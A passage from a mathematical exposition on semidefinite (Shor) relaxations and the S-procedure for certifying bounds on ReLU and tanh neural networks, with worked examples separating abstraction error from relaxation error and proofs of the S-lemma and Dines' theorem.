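$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}.$$

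It is the average of two signals that the neuron can produce, $(x,y)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. Averages like this do not loosen the bound, because an average output cannot exceed the larger of the two outputs.

The relaxation is loose because it allows matrices that satisfy the constraints only on average. In Pólik and Terlaky's example, $u$ and $v$ must both be at least 1. The points $(u,v)=(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ each have a negative coordinate, so neither is allowed. But the average of their matrices satisfies all four constraints, because the averages of $u^2$ and $v^2$ are 1 and the averages of $u$ and $v$ are 0. The average of $uv$ is −1, below the true minimum of 1. Points farther out, $(t,-t)$ and $(-t,t)$, lower the average of $uv$ to $-t^2$, so the relaxation gives no lower bound.

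### When the two problems have equal values

The inequality between the two problems allows the best S-procedure bound to be strictly above the value of the Shor relaxation. Ahmadi and Hall rule out this gap in their proof of Yakubovich's theorem by showing that both problems are strictly feasible. The multiplier problem is strictly feasible if some $d$ and some multipliers, positive for inequalities and of either sign for equations, make the matrix positive definite. The Shor relaxation is strictly feasible if some positive definite $X$ satisfies the equations exactly and all the inequalities strictly. When both conditions hold, the two values are equal and both problems attain them. For equal values alone, it is enough that one problem is strictly feasible and the other has at least one feasible point.

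ReLU networks with inputs in a box always meet the condition on the multiplier side. One suitable choice gives the box constraints multiplier 1 and each layer's ReLU equations a positive multiplier much smaller than the one before. The squares from each layer then outweigh the cross terms that the next layer adds, and a large enough $d$ compensates for the linear terms and constants. Every real input also provides a feasible $X$ for the Shor relaxation. The best S-procedure bound therefore equals the Shor value for these networks.

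Sometimes no choice of multipliers attains the best bound that the S-procedure can approach. Suppose the only constraint is $-x^2\ge 0$, which forces $x=0$, and the claim is $x\le d$. The S-procedure needs $d-x+\tau x^2\ge 0$ for all $x$, so $d$ must be at least $1/(4\tau)$. Increasing $\tau$ brings this bound as close to 0 as we like, but no finite $\tau$ proves $x\le 0$. In the Shor relaxation, the constraint becomes $X_{xx}\le 0$, so no feasible matrix is positive definite. The same problem arises when an input coordinate's interval has shrunk to a point, and substituting the coordinate's known value removes it.

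Many solvers compute the multipliers and the matrix $X$ together. If the optimal $X$ has rank one, its last column is a vector that satisfies all the constraints and reaches the bound, so the bound is exact. For a ReLU network encoded with the three exact conditions per neuron, the first entries of that column are a worst-case input. If $X$ has a higher rank, the bound may or may not be exact. For example, the absolute-value network reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends of the interval, and averaging the rank-one matrices for those two points gives an optimal $X$ of rank two, even though the bound is exact.

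## Two sources of conservatism: abstraction error and relaxation error

A rank-one solution of the Shor relaxation shows that the bound is the best possible under the chosen quadratic constraints. The network may still never reach that bound, because the constraints can admit signals that no input produces. A bound can therefore be too weak because of the constraints, the relaxation, or both. Separating the two errors requires three numbers: the network's true optimum, the optimum under the quadratic constraints, and the relaxation's bound.

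Suppose we want an upper bound on an output $g$. The true value is the largest output the network reaches on the input set. The abstract value is the largest $g(v)$ over all vectors $v$ that satisfy the chosen constraints. The certified bound is the smallest $d$ for which the S-procedure proves $g\le d$, or the limit of such $d$ if no multipliers attain it. They always come in the same order:

$$\text{true value}\ \le\ \text{abstract value}\ \le\ \text{certified bound}.$$

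The first inequality holds because every signal in the network satisfies the constraints, and the second is the soundness of the S-procedure. The total error splits accordingly:

$$\underbrace{\text{certified}-\text{true}}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{(\text{abstract}-\text{true})}_{\text{abstraction error}}+\underbrace{(\text{certified}-\text{abstract})}_{\text{relaxation error}} .$$

For a lower bound the order is reversed, and the errors are the same distances with the signs changed.

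"Lossless" refers only to relaxation error. A lossless S-procedure proves everything that follows from the constraints, but that may be very little if the constraints are poor. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses "relaxation gap" for the difference between the optimal values of the exact and relaxed problems. The paper starts from an exact description of a ReLU network, so its abstract value equals the true value and the gap is purely relaxation error.

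### A ReLU with only its sector bound

Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, and keep just two constraints:

$$1-x^2\ge 0,\qquad y(x-y)\ge 0 .$$

What is the lowest possible $y$? For the real neuron it is 0. The second constraint only places $y$ between 0 and $x$, so at $x=-1$ it allows every $y$ from −1 to 0, and the abstract value is −1. The S-procedure proves exactly this bound:

$$y+1=\tfrac12(1-x^2)+y(x-y)+\tfrac12\left[(x-y)^2+(1+y)^2\right].$$

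The abstraction error is 1 and the relaxation error is 0. A better solver or better multipliers cannot improve the bound, because the point $(-1,-1)$ satisfies both constraints. The proof needs another fact about the neuron, and here $y\ge 0$ is enough to give the correct bound.

The same two constraints give an exact upper bound. On the set they describe, $y$ is at most 1, which is also the neuron's true maximum, and the S-procedure proves this with multipliers ½ and 1. The abstraction error therefore depends on which bound is being proved, and a crude description of a neuron may add no error to one output bound but a lot to another.

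### An exact description with a loose bound

Now let $x$ range from −7 to 1 and use the full description of the ReLU:

$$(x+7)(1-x)\ge 0,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y(x-y)=0 .$$

These constraints admit exactly the pairs $(x,y)$ that the neuron produces. The true value and the abstract value of the maximum are both 1. The S-procedure, however, proves only $y\le\tfrac43$, through the identity

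$$\tfrac43-y=\tfrac1{12}(x+7)(1-x)+\tfrac13\,y(x-y)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac32+\tfrac x2-y\right)^2 .$$

We can check this by expanding the three terms on the right. The first is $-\tfrac1{12}x^2-\tfrac1{12}x+\tfrac7{12}$ and the second is $\tfrac13xy-\tfrac13y^2$. The third is $\tfrac1{12}x^2+\tfrac13y^2-\tfrac13xy+\tfrac1{12}x-y+\tfrac34$. Everything cancels except $\tfrac43-y$.

To show that no multipliers do better, take two signals, $(x,y)=(-3,0)$ with weight 5/9 and $(3,3)$ with weight 4/9. Their weighted averages are

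| Function | At (−3, 0) | At (3, 3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x+7)(1-x)$ | 16 | −20 | 0 |
| $y(x-y)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ | 0 | 3 | 4/3 |
| $y-x$ | 3 | 0 | 5/3 |

Suppose some multipliers prove the bound $d$, so that

$$d-y-\gamma(x+7)(1-x)-\lambda\,y(x-y)-\nu(y-x)-\eta\,y\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all }x,y .$$

The weighted average of the left side over the two signals is then nonnegative, which gives $d-\tfrac43-\tfrac53\nu-\tfrac43\eta\ge 0$. Since $\nu$ and $\eta$ are nonnegative, $d$ is at least 4/3. The abstraction error is 0 and the relaxation error is 1/3.

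In the Shor relaxation, these two signals form the optimal matrix, with the variables in the order $(x,y,1)$:

$$X=\tfrac59\begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}+\tfrac49\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}=\begin{pmatrix}9&4&-\tfrac13\\[2pt]4&4&\tfrac43\\[2pt]-\tfrac13&\tfrac43&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both signals are input-output pairs of a ReLU, but the input 3 lies outside the interval. The relaxation requires the interval constraint to hold only on average, so the surplus at $x=-3$ offsets the violation at $x=3$. The neuron outputs 0 at $x=-3$, so this surplus adds nothing to the output.

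This trick fails on the interval from −1 to 1. The left side of the constraint $1-x^2\ge 0$ is largest at $x=0$, where it equals 1. If we put weight $w$ on an input $t>1$ and the rest on 0, the constraint holds on average only if $wt^2\le 1$. The average output $wt$ is then at most $1/t$, which is less than 1. This is why the same constraints gave the exact bound on the shorter interval.

Brown and colleagues trace relaxation gaps to the same cause, which they describe as a constraint that holds for a sum of rank-one terms but fails for some of them. They also show that linear equations do not fail this way if the relaxation contains each equation together with its square. If the average of $(a^\top v-b)^2$ is zero, every term has to satisfy $a^\top v=b$, because squares are never negative. Inequalities can still fail for individual terms, and so can the ReLU equation on its own, since positive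 and negative values of $y(x-y)$ can average to zero.

### Which activations cause which error

A ReLU network of any depth has no abstraction error if its constraints describe the input set exactly and include the three exact conditions for every neuron. All of the conservatism then comes from dropping the rank condition, as in the relaxation for one hidden layer in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026).

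The input set can add its own abstraction error. Interval constraints describe a box exactly. For a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply pairs of those inequalities. For the quadrant $x_1\ge 0$, $x_2\ge 0$, this leaves only $x_1x_2\ge 0$, which also admits the opposite quadrant. They state that the description is exact if no point violates all the linear inequalities at once, a condition the quadrant fails. Keeping the original linear inequalities alongside the products would also exclude the extra points.

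Smooth activations have a positive abstraction error for most claims, because a sector is a region and the activation is a curve inside it. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ equals ½ at $x=0$, so it needs a shifted sector. Its slope is between 0 and ¼, so $y-\tfrac12$ lies between 0 and $x/4$. At $x=2$ the sector allows any $y$ from 0.5 to 1, while the sigmoid is about 0.881.

Both errors can occur in the same bound. Let $y=\tanh(x)$ with $x$ between 1 and 2, and look for the lowest output. The true value is $\tanh(1)\approx 0.762$. The constraints $y(x-y)\ge 0$ and $1-y^2\ge 0$ allow $y=0$, so the abstract value is 0. The S-procedure does slightly worse still and proves only $y\ge-\tfrac1{24}$:

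$$y+\tfrac1{24}=\tfrac16(x-1)(2-x)+\tfrac23\,y(x-y)+\tfrac23\left(y+\tfrac34-\tfrac x2\right)^2 .$$

This is the best it can do, because the signal $(1.5,0)$ with weight 35/36 and the signal $(-1.5,-1.5)$ with weight 1/36 satisfy all the constraints on average, and their average output is $-\tfrac1{24}$.

### Which remedy acts on which error

The tanh example shows the effect of two common improvements. One adds the constraint $y\ge 0$. The other replaces the general sector with the local one for inputs from 1 to 2, where $y$ lies between $0.482x$ and $0.762x$.

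| Constraints on the neuron | Abstract value | Certified bound | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sector and $1-y^2\ge0$ | 0 | −0.042 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| The same, with $y\ge 0$ added | 0 | 0 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Local sector | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.280 | 0 |

The inequality $y\ge 0$ is redundant here because the sector bound already implies it for positive $x$. Adding it removes no point from the abstract set and so cannot change the abstract value, but it gives the S-procedure another multiplier, which removes the relaxation error. A local sector makes the abstract set smaller, so it can reduce the abstraction error. In this example it also happens to remove the relaxation error.

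Tightening the abstraction does not always improve the certified bound. In Pólik and Terlaky's example, the constraints $u^2\ge 1$ and $v^2\ge 1$ alone allow $uv$ to be arbitrarily negative. Adding $u\ge 0$ and $v\ge 0$ raises the minimum of $uv$ over the constraint set to 1, but the S-procedure still proves no lower bound. The added constraints therefore replace an infinite abstraction error with an infinite relaxation error. They look useless if we consider only the certified bound, but they become useful when combined with the right redundant constraints.

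Some redundant constraints are more useful than others. For the ReLU on $[-7,1]$, adding the linear inequalities $x+7\ge 0$ and $1-x\ge 0$ leaves the bound at 4/3, because the optimal matrix has an average input of −1/3, which satisfies both. Multiplying $y\ge 0$ by $1-x\ge 0$ gives a redundant quadratic constraint that closes the gap.

Splitting the input set can reduce both errors. If we cut $[-7,1]$ at 0, the neuron is inactive on one part and active on the other, and both bounds are exact. For tanh, shorter intervals give narrower sectors. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially when many neurons need splitting.

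### Solving the abstract problem on small networks

On a small network, the most direct way to tell the errors apart is to compute the abstract value with a global solver. For a ReLU network, this can be a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per neuron for whether it is active. If the description of the ReLU is exact, the abstract value equals the true value, so any gap between it and the certified bound is relaxation error. For tanh or sigmoid networks, the abstract problem is a nonconvex quadratic program and needs a different global solver. The true value must then be found separately, though running the network on many inputs gives a lower bound on the true maximum.

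*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on small ReLU networks with random weights and biases between −1 and 1. The networks had two inputs, each between −1 and 0.1. One series varied the width of a single hidden layer, and another varied the number of four-neuron hidden layers. Each configuration was tested on 100 networks. The standard relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues became looser as the networks got wider and deeper. Since the constraints describe these networks exactly, the growing gap was relaxation error.

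The researchers then rewrote the problem in nonnegative variables and required every entry of the relaxed matrix to be nonnegative. This constraint is redundant for actual signals, because products of nonnegative numbers are nonnegative. The stronger relaxation matched the exact value in all but two instances. This is good evidence that redundant constraints can remove most of the relaxation error on networks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether they also do so on larger, trained networks.

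Their experiments also involve a solver issue that is easy to confuse with relaxation error. To save time, they write the relaxed matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. The search over $Y$ is no longer convex and can stop at a local optimum. In a maximization, a local optimum may lie below the relaxation's true maximum, so its value is not a valid upper bound. To rule this out, they search for multipliers that prove the solution optimal for the relaxation. Their two-column method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of the queries, depending on the network. Passing this check does not show how large the relaxation error is, because the optimum of a loose relaxation also passes.

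### Testing the solution for rank one

For larger networks, a global solver may be too slow, but the semidefinite solver's solution $X$ can still show that the relaxation error is zero. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, recall the standard criterion that the relaxation is exact if and only if it has an optimal solution of rank one. Numerically, $X$ has rank one when one eigenvalue is positive and the others are zero up to the solver's tolerance.

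Checking for abstraction error takes one more step, a single run of the actual network on the input part of the last column of $X$. If the output agrees with the bound, both errors are zero and the input is a worst case. In the sector-only example they disagree. The optimal $X$ has rank one and comes from the signal $(-1,-1)$, but the neuron's output at $x=-1$ is 0, above the certified lower bound of −1. With the full ReLU description, such a disagreement cannot happen, apart from rounding.

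A higher rank may indicate relaxation error, as on $[-7,1]$, or a tie between several worst-case inputs, as in the absolute-value network. Adding a small term such as $0.001x$ to that network's objective breaks the tie, and the optimum is then unique, at $x=1$, and has rank one. Even when the rank stays high, running the network on any allowed input gives a lower bound on the true maximum. The total error is at most the difference between the certified bound and this lower bound.

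### Exact local Lipschitz constants

The most complete use of this test on a neural network is in Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. They study single-hidden-layer ReLU networks with inputs in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a given input $x_0$. Their local Lipschitz constant is the largest distance the output vector can move:

$$L=\max_{\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|f(x)-f(x_0)\| .$$

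The Lipschitz constant $L$ here is the output change itself, rather than the usual ratio of output change to input change. If a classifier's output vector moves by at most $L$, the difference between two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L$. No other class can therefore overtake the predicted one if $L$ is at most the predicted class's smallest lead divided by $\sqrt2$.

The claim $L^2-\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|^2\ge 0$ is quadratic in the input and the neurons' outputs, so the S-procedure applies. One multiplier is for the constraint that the input lies in the ball. For the neurons, with inputs $z_i$ and outputs $y_i$, the method uses the ReLU equations and all products of pairs of the nonnegative quantities $1$, $y_i$ and $y_i-z_i$. The products with $1$ give the two linear ReLU conditions, which together with the equations describe the ReLU exactly, so the remaining products are redundant.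 If the optimal dual matrix has rank one, the bound equals $L$ and the matrix contains a worst-case input.

The first test used a random network with three inputs, six ReLUs and three outputs, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The solver returned a bound of 0.1088 in 0.053 seconds, with a dual matrix of rank one. The extracted input was at distance 0.1000 from $x_0$ and moved the network's output by 0.1088, so the bound was exact to the digits shown.

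The second test used a trained classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 500 ReLUs and ten outputs. The full problem was too large to solve, so Ebihara and colleagues first reduced the network. On the ball, the input of neuron $i$ stays within $\varepsilon\|w_i\|$ of its value at $x_0$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's row of weights. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these ranges fix the sign of the input to all but 26 of the 500 ReLUs, and only those 26 remain as ReLUs in the reduced network. The reduced network agrees with the original on the ball, so the reduction adds neither abstraction error nor relaxation error.

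The reduced problem still had a dual matrix with 811 rows, mostly because of the 784 pixels, and took 2,289 seconds to solve. The bound was 0.1416, and the dual matrix again had rank one. Running the original network on the extracted image also moved the output by 0.1416. The safety threshold for this image, a correctly classified 2, was 0.1485, so no perturbation of length 0.1 or less changes the classification.

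This settles the question for that image and radius, but it is weaker evidence about how often the S-procedure is exact in practice. The image vector has length 9.97, so the perturbations are about 1% of its length, and the network is close to affine on such a small ball. A larger radius leaves more neurons undecided, which makes the problem slower to solve and can make the relaxation looser.

Ebihara and colleagues remark that the exactness test is unavailable with two smaller sets of multipliers, one based on slope restrictions and the other from Fazlyab and colleagues. They are right about the first set, which reduces to the sector bound when there is one neuron. The point $(-1,-1)$ satisfies that bound but is not on the ReLU graph, so a rank-one solution need not come from the network. The remark seems too strong for the second set. Those multipliers include the three exact ReLU conditions,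 so a rank-one solution satisfies them and comes from an actual input. Having fewer redundant constraints may make rank-one solutions rarer, but finding one still proves exactness.

### Exactness conditions that need no solver

More recently, researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee a rank-one solution. Azuma and colleagues prove that one exists for a single ReLU when the midpoint of its input interval, including the bias, is nonnegative. The interval $[-1,1]$, with midpoint 0, meets this condition, but $[-7,1]$, with midpoint −3, does not.

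*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows that a stronger, order-two relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer in which each undecided ReLU shares input variables with at most one other. The multipliers in this relaxation can be quadratic polynomials instead of numbers. Once preprocessing has found the undecided neurons, we can check from the weights which of them share inputs.

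The ordinary relaxation can be inexact for a single-layer network whose inputs form a ball. An interval is a one-dimensional ball, and on $[-7,1]$ the relaxation has the value 4/3 while the true maximum is 1. Azuma and colleagues also state a theorem that the relaxation has a rank-one solution for every such network, and *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* lists this among the known exact cases, but the interval example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Its proof appears to go wrong where it treats certain coefficients as fixed although they depend on the vectors being optimized. For ball inputs, checking the rank of the computed solution is safer than relying on this theorem.

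## Why one quadratic constraint loses nothing

On the interval from −7 to 1, the S-procedure overshoots the maximum of a single ReLU by 1/3, although its constraints describe the neuron exactly. An error of this kind needs at least two constraints. With one quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly, the relaxation error is always zero. This is the S-lemma, Yakubovich's theorem of 1971. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be quadratic functions of $n$ real variables, and suppose that $q_1(\bar v)>0$ for some $\bar v$. Then the claim

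$$q_0(v)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with } q_1(v)\ge 0$$

is true if and only if there is a number $\tau\ge 0$ with

$$q_0(v)-\tau\,q_1(v)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } v .$$

Neither function has to be convex, and the set where $q_1\ge 0$ may consist of separate pieces. For example, the constraint $xy\ge 1$ describes two regions bounded by the branches of a hyperbola. On both regions $x^2+y^2\ge 2$, and we can prove this with the multiplier 2, because $x^2+y^2-2-2(xy-1)=(x-y)^2\ge 0$.

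Ahmadi and Hall use the lemma to turn the problem of minimizing any quadratic function under one quadratic constraint into a semidefinite program. They point out that we can solve this problem efficiently even though it is nonconvex. In terms of duality, *Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) states that the multiplier problem and the Shor relaxation both have zero gap to the original problem.

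### Strict feasibility

The condition $q_1(\bar v)>0$ is called strict feasibility, or the Slater condition, and the lemma can fail without it. The constraint $-x^2\ge 0$, from the earlier example of a bound that no multiplier attains, holds only at $x=0$, so it implies $x\ge 0$. No multiplier $\tau\ge 0$ proves this, because $x+\tau x^2$ is negative at $x=-1$ if $\tau=0$ and at $x=-1/(2\tau)$ if $\tau>0$.

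The S-procedure loses very little in that example, since large multipliers come arbitrarily close to the claim, but with two variables it can fail to prove any lower bound. The constraint $-y^2\ge 0$ forces $y=0$ and therefore implies $yz\ge 0$. A proof of the weaker claim $yz\ge -d$ would need $d+yz+\tau y^2\ge 0$ everywhere. At $y=1$ the left side is $d+z+\tau$, which is negative once $z$ is negative enough, so no finite $d$ works. The Shor relaxation gives the correct value 0, since a positive semidefinite matrix with $X_{yy}=0$ must also have $X_{yz}=0$. Without strict feasibility, the gap between these two dual problems can therefore be infinite.

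Ahmadi and Hall give a quick test for strict feasibility. A quadratic constraint is strictly feasible exactly when its enlarged matrix has a positive eigenvalue. If the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, $q_1$ is never positive, so the constraint holds only where $q_1=0$. That set is either empty or the solution set of linear equations, which we can substitute into the problem. A ball of positive radius always passes the test, because its centre satisfies the constraint strictly.

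A single equation $q(v)=0$ needs its own version of the lemma, because no point satisfies both $q\ge 0$ and $-q\ge 0$ strictly. Pólik and Terlaky state a version for a $q$ that takes both signs and is strictly convex or strictly concave, such as the quadratic that defines a sphere.

### A separating line

Yakubovich's proof starts by mapping every $v$ to a point in the plane with coordinates $(q_0(v),q_1(v))$. The set of all these points is the image of the pair. The claim is true exactly when the image misses the region

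$$K=\{(a,b):\ a<0,\ b\ge 0\},$$

since a point in $K$ comes from a $v$ that satisfies the constraint and violates the claim. A multiplier $\tau$ has a geometric meaning too. It gives a line $a=\tau b$ through the origin with the image on the side $a-\tau b\ge 0$ and $K$ on the other.

A line can always separate two disjoint convex sets. The region $K$ is convex, but the image might curve around it so that no line separates them. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021) show in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* that, under strict feasibility, multipliers exist exactly when the convex hull of the image (the smallest convex set that contains it) does not intersect the region where the claim fails and all constraints hold. This result applies to any number of constraints and to functions of any kind.

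This criterion also explains the loss on $[-7,1]$, because points of the convex hull are weighted averages of image points. The two signals that give the bound 4/3 satisfy every constraint on average, but their average value of $1-y$ is −1/3. So for the claim $y\le 1$, the hull intersects the forbidden region even though the image does not.

### Dines' theorem

Quadratic forms have no linear or constant terms, and Dines proved that the image of any pair of them is convex. Pólik and Terlaky prove this with a rotation, and the argument below is theirs in slightly different notation.

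Let $f$ and $g$ be the two forms, and take two image points, $p=(f(a),g(a))$ and $r=(f(b),g(b))$. We must show that the image contains the segment between them. Multiplying a vector by $s$ multiplies both forms by $s^2$, so the image contains the ray from the origin through each of its points. If $p$, $r$ and the origin lie on one line, these rays cover the segment.

Otherwise there is a linear function $\ell$ on the plane with $\ell(p)=\ell(r)=1$. Consider the vector $a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$ as $\theta$ grows from 0 to $\pi/2$. Its image point is

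$$p\cos^2\theta+r\sin^2\theta+w\sin 2\theta ,$$

where the fixed vector $w$ comes from the cross terms between $a$ and $b$. At this point $\ell$ has the value $1+\ell(w)\sin 2\theta$. If $\ell(w)$ is negative, we replace $b$ by $-b$, which changes the sign of $w$ and leaves $r$ alone. So we may assume that $\ell$ is at least 1 along the whole path. Dividing each point of the path by its value of $\ell$ slides it along its ray onto the line $\ell=1$, which runs through $p$ and $r$. We now have a continuous path on a line, from $p$ to $r$, and it cannot skip any point in between. Every point of the segment therefore lies on a ray that belongs to the image.

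The last step works only because the image has two coordinates, one from the constraint and one from the claim. Scaling removes one coordinate and leaves a line, where a path must pass through every point between its ends. A second constraint gives three forms, so scaling leaves a plane, where a path can go around a point. *Aggregations of quadratic inequalities and hidden hyperplane convexity* (Blekherman, Dey and Sun, 2022) gives a small example with the forms $(s+t)^2$, $s^2$ and $t^2$. Their image contains $(4,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ but not the midpoint $(2,1,1)$, since $(s+t)^2$ can only be 0 or 4 when $s^2=t^2=1$.

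### From forms to functions with linear terms

For forms, the rest of the proof is short. The image is convex and misses $K$, so some line separates them. Since the image contains the origin and $K$ comes arbitrarily close to it, the line passes through the origin. There are therefore numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, not both zero, with

$$\alpha a+\beta b\le 0\ \text{ on } K,\qquad \alpha\,q_0(v)+\beta\,q_1(v)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } v .$$

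The point $(-1,0)$ lies in $K$, so $\alpha\ge 0$. The points $(-\varepsilon,1)$ lie in $K$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, so $\beta\le 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0, $\beta$ would be negative and the second inequality would make $q_1\le 0$ everywhere, contradicting strict feasibility. So $\alpha$ is positive, and $\tau=-\beta/\alpha$ is the multiplier. In the example with $yz$ and $-y^2$, the image is the open lower half-plane together with the origin. The only line that separates it from $K$ is the horizontal axis, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$.

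Dines' theorem stops working once linear terms appear, as *On the convexity for the range set of two quadratic functions* (2025) notes. The pair $(x^2,x)$ already traces a parabola, which is a curve and not a convex set. Yakubovich's proof restores the convexity with an extra variable $t$ that turns each function into a form:

$$\tilde q(v,t)=v^\top Av+2t\,b^\top v+c\,t^2 .$$

For the parabola, the new pair is $(x^2,xt)$, and its image is the open half-plane to the right of the vertical axis, together with the origin.

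We still have to check that the claim remains true for the forms. Suppose some $(v,t)$ has $\tilde q_1(v,t)\ge 0$ and $\tilde q_0(v,t)<0$. If $t\ne 0$, then $\tilde q(v,t)=t^2q(v/t)$, so $v/t$ violates the original claim. If $t=0$, then $v^\top A_1v\ge 0$ and $v^\top A_0v<0$. Now start at a point $\bar v$ that satisfies the constraint and move along the line $\bar v+sv$:

$$q_1(\bar v+sv)=q_1(\bar v)+2s\,v^\top(A_1\bar v+b_1)+s^2\,v^\top A_1v .$$

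The first and last terms are nonnegative, and the middle term is nonnegative for one sign of $s$. The constraint therefore holds for every $s$ of that sign, while $q_0$ tends to $-\infty$ as $|s|$ grows because its leading coefficient is negative. So the original claim fails in this case too. Therefore, if the original claim is true, the corresponding claim for the forms is also true. The first part of the proof then provides $\tau$, and setting $t=1$ gives the S-lemma.

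De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty describe another way to handle linear terms. They take the image of the pair $(q_0,-q_1)$ and add every point whose coordinates are both at least as large as those of some image point. This cannot produce a false counterexample, because increasing the coordinates only makes the claim easier to satisfy and the constraint harder to satisfy. They cite a proof that the enlarged image is convex for every pair of quadratic functions.

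### A second proof, by splitting a matrix

A different proof uses the Shor relaxation. Let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be the enlarged matrices of the two functions. A counterexample in the relaxation is a positive semidefinite $X$ with corner entry 1, $\langle Q_1,X\rangle\ge 0$ and $\langle Q_0,X\rangle<0$. Suppose every such $X$ yields a $v$ that violates the original claim. Then if the claim is true, the relaxation has no counterexample, and under strict feasibility, duality gives the multiplier.

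Write $X$ as a sum of rank-one terms $p_ip_i^\top$. The constraint holds for the sum but may fail for some of the terms. Say $p_1^\top Q_1p_1>0$ and $p_2^\top Q_1p_2<0$. For any number $\alpha$, the vectors

$$\frac{p_1+\alpha p_2}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},\qquad \frac{p_2-\alpha p_1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

can replace $p_1$ and $p_2$ without changing $X$. As $\alpha$ grows from 0, the sign of $(p_1+\alpha p_2)^\top Q_1(p_1+\alpha p_2)$ changes from positive to negative, so for some $\alpha$ the value is exactly zero. We set that vector aside and repeat the step with the others until all remaining terms have the same sign. Their total is nonnegative, so every term now satisfies the constraint. The values of $Q_0$ add up to a negative number, so at least one term has a negative value. Scaling its last entry to 1 turns this term into a real counterexample. If the last entry is zero, Pólik and Terlaky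 first add a small multiple of $(\bar v,1)$, where $\bar v$ is the strictly feasible point.

The optimal matrix for the ReLU on $[-7,1]$ shows what happens when there is a second constraint. It was the average of $(-3,0)$ and $(3,3)$, and the second input lies outside the interval. With $\alpha=\sqrt5$, the rotation splits the same matrix into

$$X=\tfrac56\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}+\tfrac16\begin{pmatrix}-7\\-2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-7\\-2\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}.$$

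Both inputs are now in the interval, but neither signal comes from a ReLU, which would output 1 and 0 instead of 2 and −2. The values of $y(x-y)$ are −2 and 10, and only their weighted average is zero. The rotation has one free number, $\alpha$, and satisfying the interval constraint has already fixed it.

Ahmadi and Hall reach the same conclusion with random signs. They write $X=DD^\top$ and choose $D$ so that $D^\top Q_0D$ is diagonal. The quadratic form of this matrix then equals its trace, which is negative, on every vector with entries ±1, because the squares of the entries are all 1. The form of $D^\top Q_1D$ varies with the signs, but its average over all sign vectors is $\langle Q_1,X\rangle$, which is nonnegative, so at least one sign vector satisfies the constraint. At least one sign vector would also satisfy a second constraint, but it might not be the same one.

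### The search for the best aggregate

The S-lemma also tells us what the S-procedure can prove from several constraints. Suppose that some $\bar v$ satisfies $q_1,\dots,q_m$ strictly, and fix nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$, not all zero. The aggregate

$$q_\lambda(v)=\lambda_1q_1(v)+\dots+\lambda_mq_m(v)\ \ge\ 0$$

is a single quadratic constraint, and $q_\lambda(\bar v)>0$. If a claim follows from this aggregate, the S-lemma provides a $\tau\ge 0$ with $q_0-\tau q_\lambda\ge 0$ everywhere, and the numbers $\tau\lambda_i$ are multipliers for the original constraints. Conversely, if the S-procedure proves a claim with multipliers $\tau_i$, then $q_0\ge\sum_i\tau_iq_i$, so the claim holds wherever that sum is nonnegative. (If all $\tau_i$ are zero, the claim holds everywhere.)

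Under strict feasibility, the S-procedure therefore proves exactly the claims that follow from some single aggregate. For an upper bound on an output $g$, this means

$$\text{certified bound}=\inf_{\lambda}\ \sup\{\,g(v):\ q_\lambda(v)\ge 0\,\}.$$

Each choice of weights gives a region that contains all the signals, and the solver looks for the region on which the output stays lowest.

The exact description of a ReLU is never strictly feasible, since $y>0$ and $y>x$ rule out $y(x-y)=0$. But the argument only needs the aggregate to be strictly feasible. If the network's inputs form a box or a ball with interior points, every aggregate that gives an input constraint positive weight is strictly feasible, because at the signal of an interior input the input constraints are positive, the ReLU equations are zero and the other terms are nonnegative. An aggregate without any input constraint could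 only prove bounds that hold for all inputs.

For the ReLU on $[-7,1]$, the best multipliers were 1/12 for the interval and 1/3 for the ReLU equation. Multiplying their aggregate by 12 and simplifying gives

$$(x-2y)^2\ \le\ 7-6x ,$$

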